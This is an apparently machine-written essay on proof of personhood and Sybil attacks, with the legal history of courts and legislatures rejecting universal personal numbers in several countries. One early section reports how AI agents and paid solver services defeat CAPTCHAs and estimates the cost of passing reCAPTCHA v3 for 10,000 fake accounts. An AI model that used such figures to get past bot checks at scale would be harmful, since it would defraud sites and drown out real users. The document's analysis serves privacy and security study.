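# Proof of Personhood and the Legal Resistance to Universal Identifiers

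## What proof of personhood is and what counts as a universal identifier

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account belongs to a real person, usually one the service has not already counted. A universal identifier is a number or token, one per person, that many organisations use so that they can link their records. Computer scientists worked on proofs of personhood to stop one actor from posing as many people. Governments introduced universal identifiers mostly to run taxes, pensions and health care, and for half a century constitutions, courts and legislatures have rejected or restricted them. The two subjects are connected because the simplest way to avoid counting anyone twice is to give each person a unique number.

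AI agents, programs that can operate a browser or other software on their own, have made proof of personhood a practical matter. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for letting a person vouch for each visit to a website, puts automated traffic at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. The true share may be higher, because detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), and an agent using an ordinary browser much as a person would may do neither.

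### One operator, ten thousand accounts

Suppose a city asks its residents to vote online on a new bus route, and 4,000 of them do. One operator with 10,000 accounts could outvote them all, then use the same accounts to claim 10,000 free trials or post thousands of bad reviews of a restaurant. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many separate users. Brian Zill suggested the name, after a psychiatric case. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* explained why the problem is so hard to solve.

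Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Storing five copies of a file protects it only if they are on five separate machines. Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, the network can only test them by giving each a task that one machine could not do on behalf of two. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the network admits can pass as ρ machines. If the network does not test everyone at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of machines by reusing the same resources for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help, since enough false members can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that without a logically central, trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions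 that no large network meets.

If each person can have only one account, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts cannot generate them with software and has to find 10,000 people who will lend, sell or lose theirs. The limit also makes bans more effective. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, blamed the internet's troubles more on disposable identities than on anonymous ones, and compared the remedy to a masquerade ball that admits no latecomers. The hosts can throw out a guest who misbehaves without unmasking them, because the guest cannot return in a new costume. However, the owner of a single account can still lie or hand the account to an AI agent.

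### Why the older checks fail

Websites have mostly relied on the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In May 2025, people averaged 93.3% on the twenty puzzle types in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), far above every AI agent tested. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved a simple picture-selection puzzle every time and a harder one, called Bingo, in 80 to 90% of attempts. The paper also introduced 27 new kinds of puzzle, which the agents solved less than 10% of the time. That lead may not last, since solvers recover within months of each new defence, according to *Clear Human Web*.

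AI models' results on CAPTCHAs become more uneven as the tests get harder. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them on clean pages and 62% of the harder variants. When the test also checked how the models clicked and dragged, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 24%, and the best score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and reports about them conflict. In September 2026, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* compared Anthropic's account of a powerful Claude model that got stuck on an odd-one-out image test with reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared all forty-eight levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs, and Schneier found it hard to know what to believe.

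For a site that fears Sybil attacks, though, the skill of AI models matters less than how much it costs to pass its test by any means. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote a script, using techniques older than modern AI, that solved a rotating-picture puzzle in 0.006 seconds and got ten out of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven. Commercial services also solve puzzles for a fee. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them against four common defences, and the services beat the puzzle-based defences every time. Their list prices run from $0.10 to $5 per thousand solves, so passes for 10,000 accounts cost between $1 and $50.

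The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, a Google product that shows no puzzle and silently scores each visit from 0 to 1. They succeeded 23% of the time on average. But an operator who can retry freely needs only about 43,500 attempts to get 10,000 passes, which costs less than $220 even at the top list price and if every failure is billed. Ousat and colleagues also found that whether reCAPTCHA v3 accepted an AI agent depended strongly on whether its browser carried an established Google account. Much of the check's remaining protection therefore depends on a long-lived account with one company, which is closer to identifying the visitor than to verifying that the visitor is human.

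Phone numbers do not correspond one-to-one with people. Ford and Strauss objected in 2008 that an attacker can buy several cheap phone accounts, a person without a phone has none, and asking for the number breaks anonymity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, lists phone numbers and selfies with an identity document among the countermeasures that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or compromise their privacy. It notes AI's growing ability to simulate a real-looking person on a video call, and urges readers to reconsider how much to trust a selfie without other evidence. This is a judgement from 2024 rather than a measured pass rate, but image generation has improved since.

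### Three different questions

A website's operator may want to know who a visitor is, whether the visitor is a person, and whether the site has already counted them. A bank needs a customer's name to open an account. A newspaper that wants to keep out scrapers only needs to know that each visitor is a person. The organizers of a petition need to know that nobody has signed twice, but they don't need names.

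Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A perfect CAPTCHA would show that a person was present, but that person could solve another hundred. The scheme in *Clear Human Web* has the same limit by design. The site can verify that a person vouches for the visit but cannot tell whether two visits come from the same person, so it cannot count people. Much of the appeal of a passport check is that it seems to answer all the questions at once, but it discloses a name the petition does not need. It can also count someone more than once, because some people hold several citizenships with a passport for each.

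Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, calls digital identity "a cart pulling the horse". People can lose an identity, and others can steal or buy it, but no one can lose their personhood. Ford therefore wants online voting and debate to be based first on personhood.

A site must store something about each visitor to check whether it has already counted them. What it stores determines whether the check becomes a universal identifier.

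### One number, three files

Suppose the state gives a woman called Ana the number 48213. Her clinic files her test results under it, and the tax office files her income and address under it. A discussion forum asks for it at sign-up to prevent duplicate accounts, and stores it with the screen name she uses to write about politics. Each holds only a little information about Ana, but anyone who gets all three databases, by law, by purchase or by theft, can match the records in seconds and see her diagnosis, salary, home address and opinions together. They can do the same for everyone else in the databases. The number only has to be the same in all three places, and need not be secret or meaningful. A phone number that every site demands would work nearly as well, whatever its legal status.

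Now suppose that Ana is A7 at the clinic, Q2 at the tax office and M9 at the forum, and that nobody can work out one code from another. Each organisation can still recognise her when she comes back, and the forum can still refuse her a second account, but the three databases no longer share a column that could be used to join them. These codes are service-specific pseudonyms, which stay the same for one person at one service but differ between services. Specialists call this property unlinkability, meaning that services and issuers (the bodies that check people and grant them credentials) cannot tell that uses at different services came from the same person.

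However, pseudonyms protect only the column they replace. The clinic and the tax office probably both hold Ana's name and date of birth, and can match her records on those. The change makes a real difference at the forum, which has only a screen name.

### From pseudonym parties to personhood credentials

Douceur showed that a trusted authority could rule out Sybil attacks. But as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes, he did not explain how the authority could make sure that each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person process. Ford and Strauss proposed an in-person one. Because a person can be in only one place at a time, local groups would hold "pseudonym parties" on the same day each year. Attendees would receive a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off, without having to give their names. The certificate would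 entitle its holder to one account at each participating service. Someone could keep a professional profile on LinkedIn and another profile on a dating site, and no one could connect them even if the two companies pooled their data. But users would have to trust the people running the server that turned certificates into accounts not to reveal which accounts belonged to the same person.

*Proof-of-Personhood*, a 2017 paper by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne, including Ford, introduced the term. It proposes a cryptocurrency in which every person, rather than every computer or coin, has an equal chance of creating new money. The design keeps the pseudonym party, an in-person gathering whose doors close at a fixed time, but removes the need for a server that knows which accounts belong to the same person. Each attendee brings a public key and keeps the matching private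 key, and the organisers publish the list of public keys. To open an account with a service, the attendee signs a message for that service with a linkable ring signature, which shows that the signer holds one of the listed keys but not which one. Checking the signature also produces a tag, which is always the same for the same person at the same service. If the tag is already in its database, the service refuses the account.

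Later designs call such a tag a nullifier. Its general form is N = F(x, s), where x is the person's secret and s is the name of the service. F is easy to compute, but nobody can recover x from N or tell that F(x, clinic) and F(x, forum) come from the same x.

Current proposals usually combine the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the user proves that they know the secret behind one of the credentials the issuer has granted, and that the nullifier comes from that secret and the site's name. The site can verify this without learning which credential is involved. However, the proof does not show whether the issuer enrolled someone more than once. If it enrolled the same person twice, that person's proofs from both credentials would be valid.

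Somebody must therefore stop people from enrolling twice, usually through deduplication, which means comparing each new enrolee with everyone already enrolled. A pseudonym party avoids this by enrolling everybody at once. An issuer that enrols people all year round cannot, and its task gets harder as the list grows. With a million people on the list and a one-in-a-million chance of a false match in each comparison, an honest newcomer has about a 63% chance of matching a stranger. Deduplication also needs something stable to compare, such as a face, an iris or an entry in a civil register, so the issuer handles, at least at enrolment, something very like the universal identifier that the pseudonyms are meant to avoid.

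In 2024 Adler and colleagues combined these pieces into the personhood credential, a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person at most one, and there could be many issuers, governmental or private. World, a project that scans irises with a device called the Orb, aims to provide a single check worldwide. European governments are building identity wallets, phone apps that hold official credentials, and *Clear Human Web* cites a European Commission paper under which having the official identity data would be enough to indicate that a user is human. Other people reject any rule of one account per person, however good the cryptography. They disagree with the builders, who also disagree with one another, about whether a credential whose uses nobody can link is still a universal identifier, whether it would stay within its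 original purpose, whom it would shut out, and whether it would even stop the operator with 10,000 accounts. European judges and constitution-writers worked out the legal objection to a single personal number long before these schemes or concerns about AI agents.

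## Why European constitutions and courts rejected a single personal number

In the 1960s and 1970s European governments moved their records from card indexes to computers, and several wanted to link the records by giving each resident a single number. Names and addresses change, and strangers can share a name, so a clerk who searches by name will sometimes open the wrong file. The objections that prevailed in West Germany, France, Portugal and Hungary overlapped but led to different prohibitions. Portugal's constitution bans the number itself. French law kept an existing number but controlled who could use it. Hungary's constitutional court struck down a number that anyone could use for any purpose. Germany's constitutional court condemned the complete personal profile that a number would make possible, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the ruling also prohibits the number.

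### Germany in 1969: a limit on cataloguing people

The earliest ruling, *Mikrozensus* (1969), came from West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. The microcensus was a compulsory survey of about one percent of the population, and from 1960 the law let it ask about holiday and recreational trips. The judges upheld the question, reasoning that although holidays belong to private life, people do not take them in secret, and the survey did not force anyone to reveal intimate matters.

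Before reaching that result, the judges set a limit. Human dignity is the highest value in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state violates it by treating a person as a mere object. The state therefore could not claim a right to forcibly register and catalogue people's whole personality, as if taking stock of goods, even for anonymous statistics. The case involved no personal number and no linking of files, so the court forbade only the complete catalogue.

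The word "catalogue" carried weight because of the Nazi period. In the May 1939 census, the government made households fill in supplementary cards stating whether each grandparent was Jewish. Historians disagree about how far the deportation lists drew on these cards rather than on local registers. The Dutch case is clearer and more relevant to personal numbers. Before the war, Dutch municipalities recorded religion in population registers kept for ordinary purposes. The German occupiers then used those registers to find Jews.

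### The twelve-digit number of 1976

The West German government planned to give every resident a twelve-digit number under a new federal registration law. East Germany had introduced a number of the same length in 1970, which included the holder's date of birth and gave the secret police a convenient search key. *Warum ist ihre Einführung dennoch so brisant*, an article by the German civil liberties association Humanistische Union on why such numbers are contentious, calls the East German number the model for the western plan. That may overstate its influence, since the Nordic countries had older numbers.

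On 5 May 1976 the legal committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted unanimously that the number was impermissible, relying on the 1969 decision. The government and the Bundestag's interior committee disagreed. They cited the millions some federal states had already spent and the efficiency they expected, and tended to dismiss the critics as emotional or hostile to technical progress.

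Humanistische Union (1976) argued that a personal number would be hard to withdraw once introduced but easy to extend to one new field after another. The number would shift power towards the administration without anyone having voted for that, even if officials neither wanted the power nor used it at first, and citizens would change their behaviour. The paper also argued that a constitutional democracy had to plan for the possibility that an anti-democratic government would one day take over instruments that were acceptable under the government that built them.

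The legal committee rejected the number itself, regardless of any rules that might accompany it. But its vote was not a court judgment and could not bind a later parliament. The association suspected that the government had only put the plan aside until after the coming election. The vote still influenced later legislation. When the Bundestag took up a new machine-readable identity card a few years later, the bill stated that nobody would be able to use the card's serial number as a personal identifier.

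### The census judgment of 1983

The next census, planned for the spring of 1983, asked residents for their name, address, religion, occupation, working hours and means of travel to work, and about the rent and heating of their homes. Refusing to answer carried a fine. Section 9 of the Census Act also let municipalities use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let the statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local authorities. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which halted the census in April and ruled in December.

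The reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) begins with how computers had changed the handling of personal data. Clerks once had to compile files by hand, but an office could now keep personal data indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds from any distance and combine them with data from elsewhere into a partial or almost complete profile. The person concerned could not adequately control whether the profile was accurate or how others used it.

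The court reasoned that people cannot plan or decide freely if they cannot tell with reasonable certainty what the people and offices they deal with know about them. It concluded that self-determination is incompatible with a legal order in which citizens no longer know who holds what information about them, and when and on what occasion the holder got it.

Uncertainty also changes behaviour, because people who worry that someone will record their unusual conduct, store it permanently and pass it on will try not to attract attention. The court gave the example of a person who may stay away from an assembly or a citizens' initiative because they expect the authorities to register attendance. That person gives up a constitutional right although nobody has forbidden them to use it. This also harms others, because a free democracy depends on citizens taking part. The judges offered no measurements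 of this effect, and plenty of people demonstrate in front of police cameras, but the argument requires only that enough people are deterred to shrink the opposition.

The court concluded that the constitution's protection of personality must include protection against unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of personal data. It called this the right to informational self-determination, meaning the individual's authority to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their data. *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* (Albers, 2024) recounts that critics of the older approach had already argued that what others can learn from data and do with them matters more than the private sphere the data come from. Other legal writers had also formulated a right of self-determination over information before the ruling.

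In 1969 the court had considered how intimate the question was, but in 1983 it considered what officials could do with the answer. It held that under automatic processing no item of data is insignificant any more. This applies to Ana's number in the earlier example.

The right has limits, because people live in a community and information about them is also part of other people's social reality. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but the restriction must be proportionate and based on a statute clear enough for citizens to understand. The legislature must also provide organisational and procedural safeguards.

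For data about identifiable people, the most important safeguard is purpose limitation. The legislature must specify precisely, for each subject area, what officials will use the data for, and they may demand only what that purpose requires. Stockpiling identifiable data for undefined purposes is unconstitutional. The court said this protection must apply even when one authority asks another for official help. It also called for independent data protection officers because citizens cannot themselves see inside the computers.

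Statistics needed a different rule because nobody can list every use of a census in advance. The court allowed the state to gather census data for many purposes but required it to keep them separate from the rest of the administration, keep them secret as long as they could be traced to a person, and anonymize them as early as possible. It therefore upheld the census questions, subject to additional safeguards. It also upheld transfers for scientific research. It struck down the comparison with the residents' registers and the transfers to ministries and municipalities because they mixed statistics with the everyday administration of individuals, and citizens could not foresee which office would use their answers or why.

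### What the judges wrote about a uniform identifier

The judges mentioned a personal number twice, although nobody had proposed one in the Census Act. The first time, they explained that the census did not amount to a forbidden catalogue of the person because it showed only single areas of life, such as housing. They would have judged differently if officials had been able to link the answers without limit to other authorities' sensitive files, or to gain access to such a network of data through a uniform personal identifier or some other ordering feature.

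In the second passage, the Bundesverfassungsgericht considers the argument that the state could have intruded less on citizens by combining its registers, which already held most of the information, instead of using a questionnaire. The full text shows that the court rejected this alternative as impermissible. Combining the registers would require measures such as a uniform identifier for all registers and files, "or its substitute", which would be "a decisive step" towards registering and cataloguing individual citizens in their whole personality.

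The court's official English translation omits the sentences about the decisive step and renders the German word for "permissible" as "viable", so a reader who knows only the English version will underestimate how firmly the court expressed itself. The words "or its substitute" also matter because they extend the objection to any code that functions as a common number, whatever it is called.

Even so, the judges described the identifier as a step towards something forbidden. They struck down specific transfers of data, and their remarks on a personal number explained why the census was lawful and a proposed alternative was not. People at the time still took the remarks seriously. A 1984 notice to Germany's statutory accident insurers, kept by their umbrella body DGUV, presents the judgment as confirming the legal committee's 1976 view.

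### Hungary: a number without a purpose

The Hungarian court went further, in a case about an existing number. Foldes and Pinter, in *Universal ID numbers in three Visegrad countries*, describe how the communist state assigned every citizen a number from 1974. Officials could use it to link the records that employers, schools, doctors, the party and often the political police kept on the same person. Informers were widespread in workplaces, apartment buildings and churches, and Foldes and Pinter report that more than a million of Hungary's ten million people were under observation.

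Hungary's Constitutional Court began work in January 1990. Within months it ruled that a ministerial decree could not oblige people to disclose their personal number, and in April 1991 it struck down the number itself in Decision 15/1991. *Az alkotmánybírósági gyakorlat* (Gárdos-Orosz and Zakariás, 2022), a collection of the court's leading cases, sets out the principles of the decision. One holds that a general, uniform personal identifier usable without restriction is unconstitutional. Another forbids stockpiling data for a use that nobody has yet defined. A third permits connecting data systems only if every item of data meets all the conditions for its transfer.

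Like the German court, the court began with the number's purpose, but it reached a stricter conclusion. According to Foldes and Pinter, it held that no safeguard could make up for the lack of a defined purpose. When anyone may use a number, whoever holds it can assemble information about a person from many places, while that person does not know what the holder knows. The court considered this position humiliating. It also saw a danger that private organisations would gain power over people through the number, and that the state could then extend its own power by using the data they had gathered.

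The court rejected the state's main counterargument, efficiency, because nobody had shown that so serious a restriction was the only way to run an efficient administration. It demanded what TASZ (2024), the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), calls the doctrine of divided information systems, which gives each authority only the data its own legal task requires. TASZ traces the idea to the German court's view that nobody may treat the state as a single holder of data. Hungary's court deliberately kept to the rule in later cases, including one on the criminal records system that HCLU's *Unconstitutional Criminal Registry* describes.

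The government tried several times to keep the old number. In 1994 the court annulled a decree that used it for social security. In 1995 it refused a four-year extension of the transition period because nothing guaranteed that the legislature would not ask for another. In 1996 parliament divided the system into a tax number, a health insurance number and a third number for the population register and other listed uses such as elections, firearms and land. The third was the old universal number, renamed and restricted to far fewer uses. Registers exchange data about a person using temporary connection codes, which must differ from all three numbers.

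Hungary's history does not fully explain this outcome, since the Czech Republic and Slovakia inherited a universal birth number from the same kind of regime and kept it. Foldes and Pinter, writing in the late 2000s, found that Czech authorities and private firms used the number widely, and that the main response was a 2004 amendment with penalties for unauthorised use. Slovaks worried about disclosure of the number but hardly about its existence. The Hungarian court's president, László Sólyom, leaned towards the German model of data protection, which probably made a difference. The decision's formal status has since weakened, because a 2013 constitutional amendment repealed the court's rulings from before the 2012 constitution, though it preserved the legal effects they had already produced.

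### Portugal bans the number, France controls its use

Portugal has the plainest prohibition of the four. Article 35(5) of its constitution forbids assigning citizens a single national number. In 1973 the dictatorship had passed a law for a national identification register that used such a number. The Carnation Revolution overthrew the regime in April 1974, and the constituent assembly put the ban into the new constitution in 1976. Other paragraphs of Article 35 let ordinary law set the conditions for linking and transmitting personal data. Portugal therefore bans the number outright and regulates linkage, which is almost the reverse of the German position.

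Portugal's ban on a single personal number still allows a convenient single card. Citizens have separate civil identification, tax, social security and health service numbers, and since 2007 one card has carried all four. Anyone who copies the card has all the numbers. But because of the ban, an office that has only a person's health number cannot use it to look up their tax file without a table matching the two numbers.

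France already had a personal number. The statistical service of the Vichy regime, which governed under German occupation, devised it in 1941, and for a time its first digit identified Jews and Muslims in Algeria. After the war it became the social security number. In the early 1970s INSEE, the national statistics institute, set out to computerise its register of people and use the number as the common key to administrative files. It called the project SAFARI, an acronym for an automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals.

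On 21 March 1974 *Le Monde* disclosed the plan under a headline about a hunt for the French. Within days the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, barred new connections between the files of different ministries without his approval. A commission's work then led to the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties, which opens with the principle that computing must serve each citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. The law created an independent regulator, the CNIL. In its original form, it allowed organisations to use the national register of people for processing personal data only under a government decree, issued after consulting the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

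Messmer's order temporarily stopped ministries from linking their files, and the 1978 law required a public, justified decision for each new use of the register, but French law banned neither the number nor linkage outright. This protects people less than a constitutional ban would, because a government can seek a new decree for a new use. However, it made it possible to regulate a number that millions of people already used and that the state could not easily have withdrawn.

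### Can a court forbid linking and still allow the number?

Defenders of a common number can reasonably reply that the harm comes from the profile, and that a number is only one way to build one. Without a common number, officials can still match people by name and birth date, but they make more mistakes and so do more harm to innocent people. A court could forbid and punish the linking of records while letting each office use a reliable number for its own work.

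The German text gives this reply considerable support. In 2020, when the government proposed using its tax number across many registers, an expert opinion for the Bundestag placed the absolute constitutional limit at the comprehensive personality profile and expressly not at the identifier itself. The same opinion found that European law permits a general identifier in principle and leaves its design to member states, provided they supply suitable safeguards. Humanistische Union's *Das Registermodernisierungsgesetz ist der entscheidende Schritt zum gläsernen Menschen*, a protest against the same proposal, maintains that the court expressly banned a uniform identifier in 1983, but the wording of the ruling does not go that far. The judges ruled out one way of using registers and called the identifier a decisive step toward a forbidden result, which does not amount to prohibiting the identifier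 under all conditions.

The Hungarian decision also allows a personal number, because it rejected only an identifier usable *without restriction*. The old numbers remained after the law limited their use. Only the Portuguese constitution prohibits a single number even if its use is restricted.

But the compromise works only while the ban on linking stays in force and officials obey it, and here the critics of 1976 have the stronger argument. A common number takes years to introduce, but once it is in every file, a parliament can let the state compile profiles simply by repealing the ban, which can be done quickly. With separate numbers, a government would first have to match the records of the whole population, which takes time and is hard to hide. That delay protects people most when they can no longer rely on the courts.

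Separate numbers less clearly address the German court's worry about people who do not know who holds what information about them. Citizens cannot see inside a divided system any better than a unified one, and the judges worried as much about what people believe about the files as about what the files contain. Separation helps here only if people know about it and trust it. Hungary's system did not fully meet that condition when Foldes and Pinter wrote, because people still could not follow their own data through the administration.

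Critics can challenge a universal number without proving that it is unlawful in itself. Another expert opinion for the Bundestag held that the general identifier, as designed in the 2020 bill, was unconstitutional, partly because the state did not need it. Austria already used a different identifier for each sector of its administration, and Germany could have adapted that model at manageable cost. The opinion also warned that officials could more easily bypass the intermediaries meant to control data exchanges if both sides already held the same number. Under the proportionality test of 1983, a restriction must be necessary for its purpose. If sector numbers are enough for administration, a common number fails that test even without proof that a future government would abuse it.

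## Refusals of national identifiers outside continental Europe

The United States, Australia, Britain, the Philippines, Taiwan and Jamaica have no constitutional ban like Portugal's, but each has stopped a national identifier or an important part of one. How long such a refusal lasts depends partly on the reason for it. Parliament can pass a law if judges object that only it may create a number, and a later government can fund a card that an earlier one dropped because of its cost. An objection to what an identifier does to people is harder to answer with a new bill, but few of these defeats rested on that objection alone.

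### The National Data Center and the 1973 report

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale urged the US government to combine the statistical data that its agencies held separately, a plan that became known as the National Data Center. Its supporters wanted to study questions such as how people's earnings affected their later use of benefits, and had no interest in named individuals. But to do so the centre would have had to match each person's records from several agencies, and so keep something that identified the person.

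Members of Congress feared that the proposed National Data Center would become a national collection of dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher's House subcommittee held hearings in 1966, and two years later the House Committee on Government Operations recommended that no work go ahead until the planners could guarantee privacy as far as possible. The centre never opened. The United States had no general privacy law to enforce the separation between statistics and everyday administration that Germany's constitutional court later required.

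Meanwhile the Social Security number, created in 1936 for pension accounts, was spreading to taxes and many other uses. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to examine computerised records, including the use of the number. Its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, is usually called the HEW report.

The committee argued against a universal identifier in the chapter *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*. It accepted that a single number would make records easier to update and merge, reduce duplication and spare people from carrying many numbers. But it objected to what organisations could then do with the records. They were already linking files, mostly without giving the people concerned any way to protest, correct the data or even find out. At best this would annoy people, and at worst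 they could lose benefits or legal status without due process.

The committee also feared that the country would acquire a universal identifier without choosing one. Few people proposed such an identifier outright, but one organisation after another picked the Social Security number because it was available. The number was a poor identifier. More than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers, and some numbers had several users. In 1938 shops across the country sold wallets containing a sample card, and many buyers mistook the number on it for their own. In 1943 employers reported 5,755 wage earners under that number.

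The committee concluded that "fear of a standard universal identifier is justified" and that the United States should not establish one "now or in the foreseeable future". It wanted legal safeguards first, and thought the country could reconsider once there was enough experience to judge whether they worked. It also recommended against any nationwide identification format, with or without the Social Security number, that would make uncontrolled linking of records more likely.

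This makes the HEW report's refusal conditional, unlike the West German legal committee's 1976 vote. The American position is easier to defend against someone who asks what harm a well-regulated number does. But the HEW committee's proposed test could show only that the safeguards had worked so far, not that a later legislature would keep them.

### Section 7 of the Privacy Act

Congress responded to the HEW report and the Watergate scandal with the Privacy Act of 1974. Section 7 makes it unlawful for any federal, state or local agency to deny a person a right, benefit or privilege provided by law because they refuse to disclose their Social Security number. An agency that asks for the number must tell the person whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, what authority it relies on and how it will use the number.

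An agency may insist on the number under two exceptions. The first applies if a federal statute requires its disclosure. The second applies if the agency keeps a system of records that was operating before 1 January 1975, and a statute or regulation from before that date required the number to verify identity. The second exception protected many of the uses that had worried the committee. The first lets Congress add new uses, as it did in 1976, when it allowed states to require the number for taxes, general public assistance, driver's licences and vehicle registration.

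Section 7 also covers only government agencies. A bank or a website can refuse to serve someone who withholds the number, unless another law forbids it. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, describes a bill that would have had a commission study the major data banks of private organisations as well as those of government. The final Act set up a temporary study commission and left most private record-keeping alone. Section 7 gives people a right to refuse some requests for the number, but does not limit how many organisations may hold it.

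### Political defeats in Australia and Britain

Australia's Labor government under Bob Hawke proposed the Australia Card in 1985, mainly to catch tax evaders and people who claimed benefits under false names. Every resident would have had a card and a number for use by the tax office, the social security department, the public health insurer and banks. Early opinion polls showed strong support. The opposition parties, which together had a majority in the Senate, rejected the bill twice, and Hawke used the deadlock to call an early election for July 1987.

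Labor won, and under the constitution it could put the bill to a joint sitting of both houses, where it had the votes. But public opposition grew quickly once people paid attention to the details. The government gave up the scheme after a retired public servant, Ewart Smith, pointed out in September that it could not operate without regulations fixing certain dates, and that the Senate alone could disallow those regulations.

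Campaigners opposed the Australia Card on principle, but the bill fell because of a drafting flaw and a hostile Senate, neither of which barred another attempt. In 1988 the government instead extended the use of the existing tax file number, with a Privacy Act to regulate it, and from 1990 it used that number to match tax and benefit records. Australians avoided the card and a general-purpose number, but officials got much of the data linkage they had wanted.

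Britain had identity cards during the Second World War and kept them for seven years afterwards. In 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman. Judges upheld his conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding a card that Parliament had introduced for wartime security. The government abolished the cards the next year.

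Tony Blair's government brought the idea back in the Identity Cards Act 2006. The Act provided for a National Identity Register holding dozens of details about each person, including fingerprints, a registration number and a log of each time someone else received information from the entry. That log could have become a record of a person's dealings with banks, employers and hospitals. The government estimated the cost at £5.8 billion over ten years, while researchers at the London School of Economics put it at £10.6 billion to £19.2 billion. In 2007 the tax authority lost two discs with the personal details of 25 million people, which made it harder to trust the state with a larger database.

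The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both promised to scrap the scheme, and in 2010 their coalition government repealed the Act. The cards became invalid in January 2011, and officials destroyed the register the following month. No court had found the scheme unlawful. The coalition cited civil liberties as well as cost, so the repeal was partly a refusal on principle, but it does not bind later Parliaments.

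In September 2025 another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID, which he presented as a way to curb illegal working and modernise access to public services. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives its projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years. Nearly 3 million people signed a parliamentary petition against it, the second-largest on record, and critics warned of surveillance. On 10 June 2026 the government was still recruiting business and civil society leaders to help build the system, according to the Cabinet Office.

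Five weeks later, as Starmer was leaving office, a spokesperson for his successor, Andy Burnham, announced that the new government would shelve the scheme and put the time and money toward needs such as the cost of living (New Vision, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026). Burnham's team did not object to the identifier in principle, and employers must still carry out right-to-work checks. The saving may also be smaller than it sounds, since SC Media notes doubts about whether the government had ever fully allocated the money.

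Digital identity has continued in Britain after the end of the national scheme. In September 2026 Burt reported in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that certified private-sector verification was close to becoming mandatory, while lawmakers were still debating the architecture of a government wallet. People may therefore still have to prove their identity digitally, but to a private company and without a new national scheme.

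### The Philippines: a number created by order

In December 1996 Philippine President Fidel Ramos signed Administrative Order 308, which created a Population Reference Number, backed by biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints), to link the files of different government agencies. Senator Blas Ople challenged the order in January 1997, and the Supreme Court struck it down in July 1998 by eight votes to six.

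Puno (1998) wrote the main opinion in *Ople vs. Torres*. He held first that only Congress could regulate the order's subject, because the order redrew the line between basic rights and state power. The dissenters replied that the order imposed no duty on anyone. Puno answered that nobody could practically refuse the card, because everyone has to deal with government agencies. On this view, an identifier can be compulsory even if no rule requires people to get it.

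Puno also held that the order would violate the right to privacy even if it did not require legislation. The government had to show that it had a compelling interest and that the order was narrowly drawn. But the order did not specify which biometrics agencies would collect, who would control the data, who could see them or for what purpose. The government's lawyer said the system would also generate population data for planning, which went beyond identification. Because people would present the number each time they used a basic service, their files could include loans, tax returns and medical reimbursements. Puno thought later regulations could not fix these gaps, because the order gave the officials who would write them almost unlimited discretion.

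Two dissenting justices disputed much of this. Santiago Kapunan thought the order would merely let people show one reliable card instead of several, and Mendoza found nothing in its text that violated privacy. Their objection has some force, because Puno was partly judging a system that did not yet exist. He replied that a court should act before the harm occurs if it can prevent it.

The privacy ground also had less support than the result suggests, with at most five of the fourteen justices endorsing it. Panganiban agreed with striking down the order only because an executive act was not enough to create such a system. Another justice joined him, and a third concurred only in the result. The law firm PNL Law recounts that in 2006 the Supreme Court upheld Executive Order 420, which unified the identity cards of government agencies. The court there treated *Ople* as having decided only that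 a national system needed legislation.

In 2018 Congress passed the Philippine Identification System Act, which gives each citizen and resident foreigner a permanent number and provides for the state to record their fingerprints, face and irises. The Act also restricts disclosure of the data and sets penalties, which the 1996 order had not done. Puno had written that the court did not oppose the government's use of computers as such, and that the right to privacy allowed narrowly focused laws with proper safeguards. The Act therefore does not defy the ruling, though its number is as universal as the one the court blocked in Ople.

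### Taiwan: fingerprints without a stated purpose

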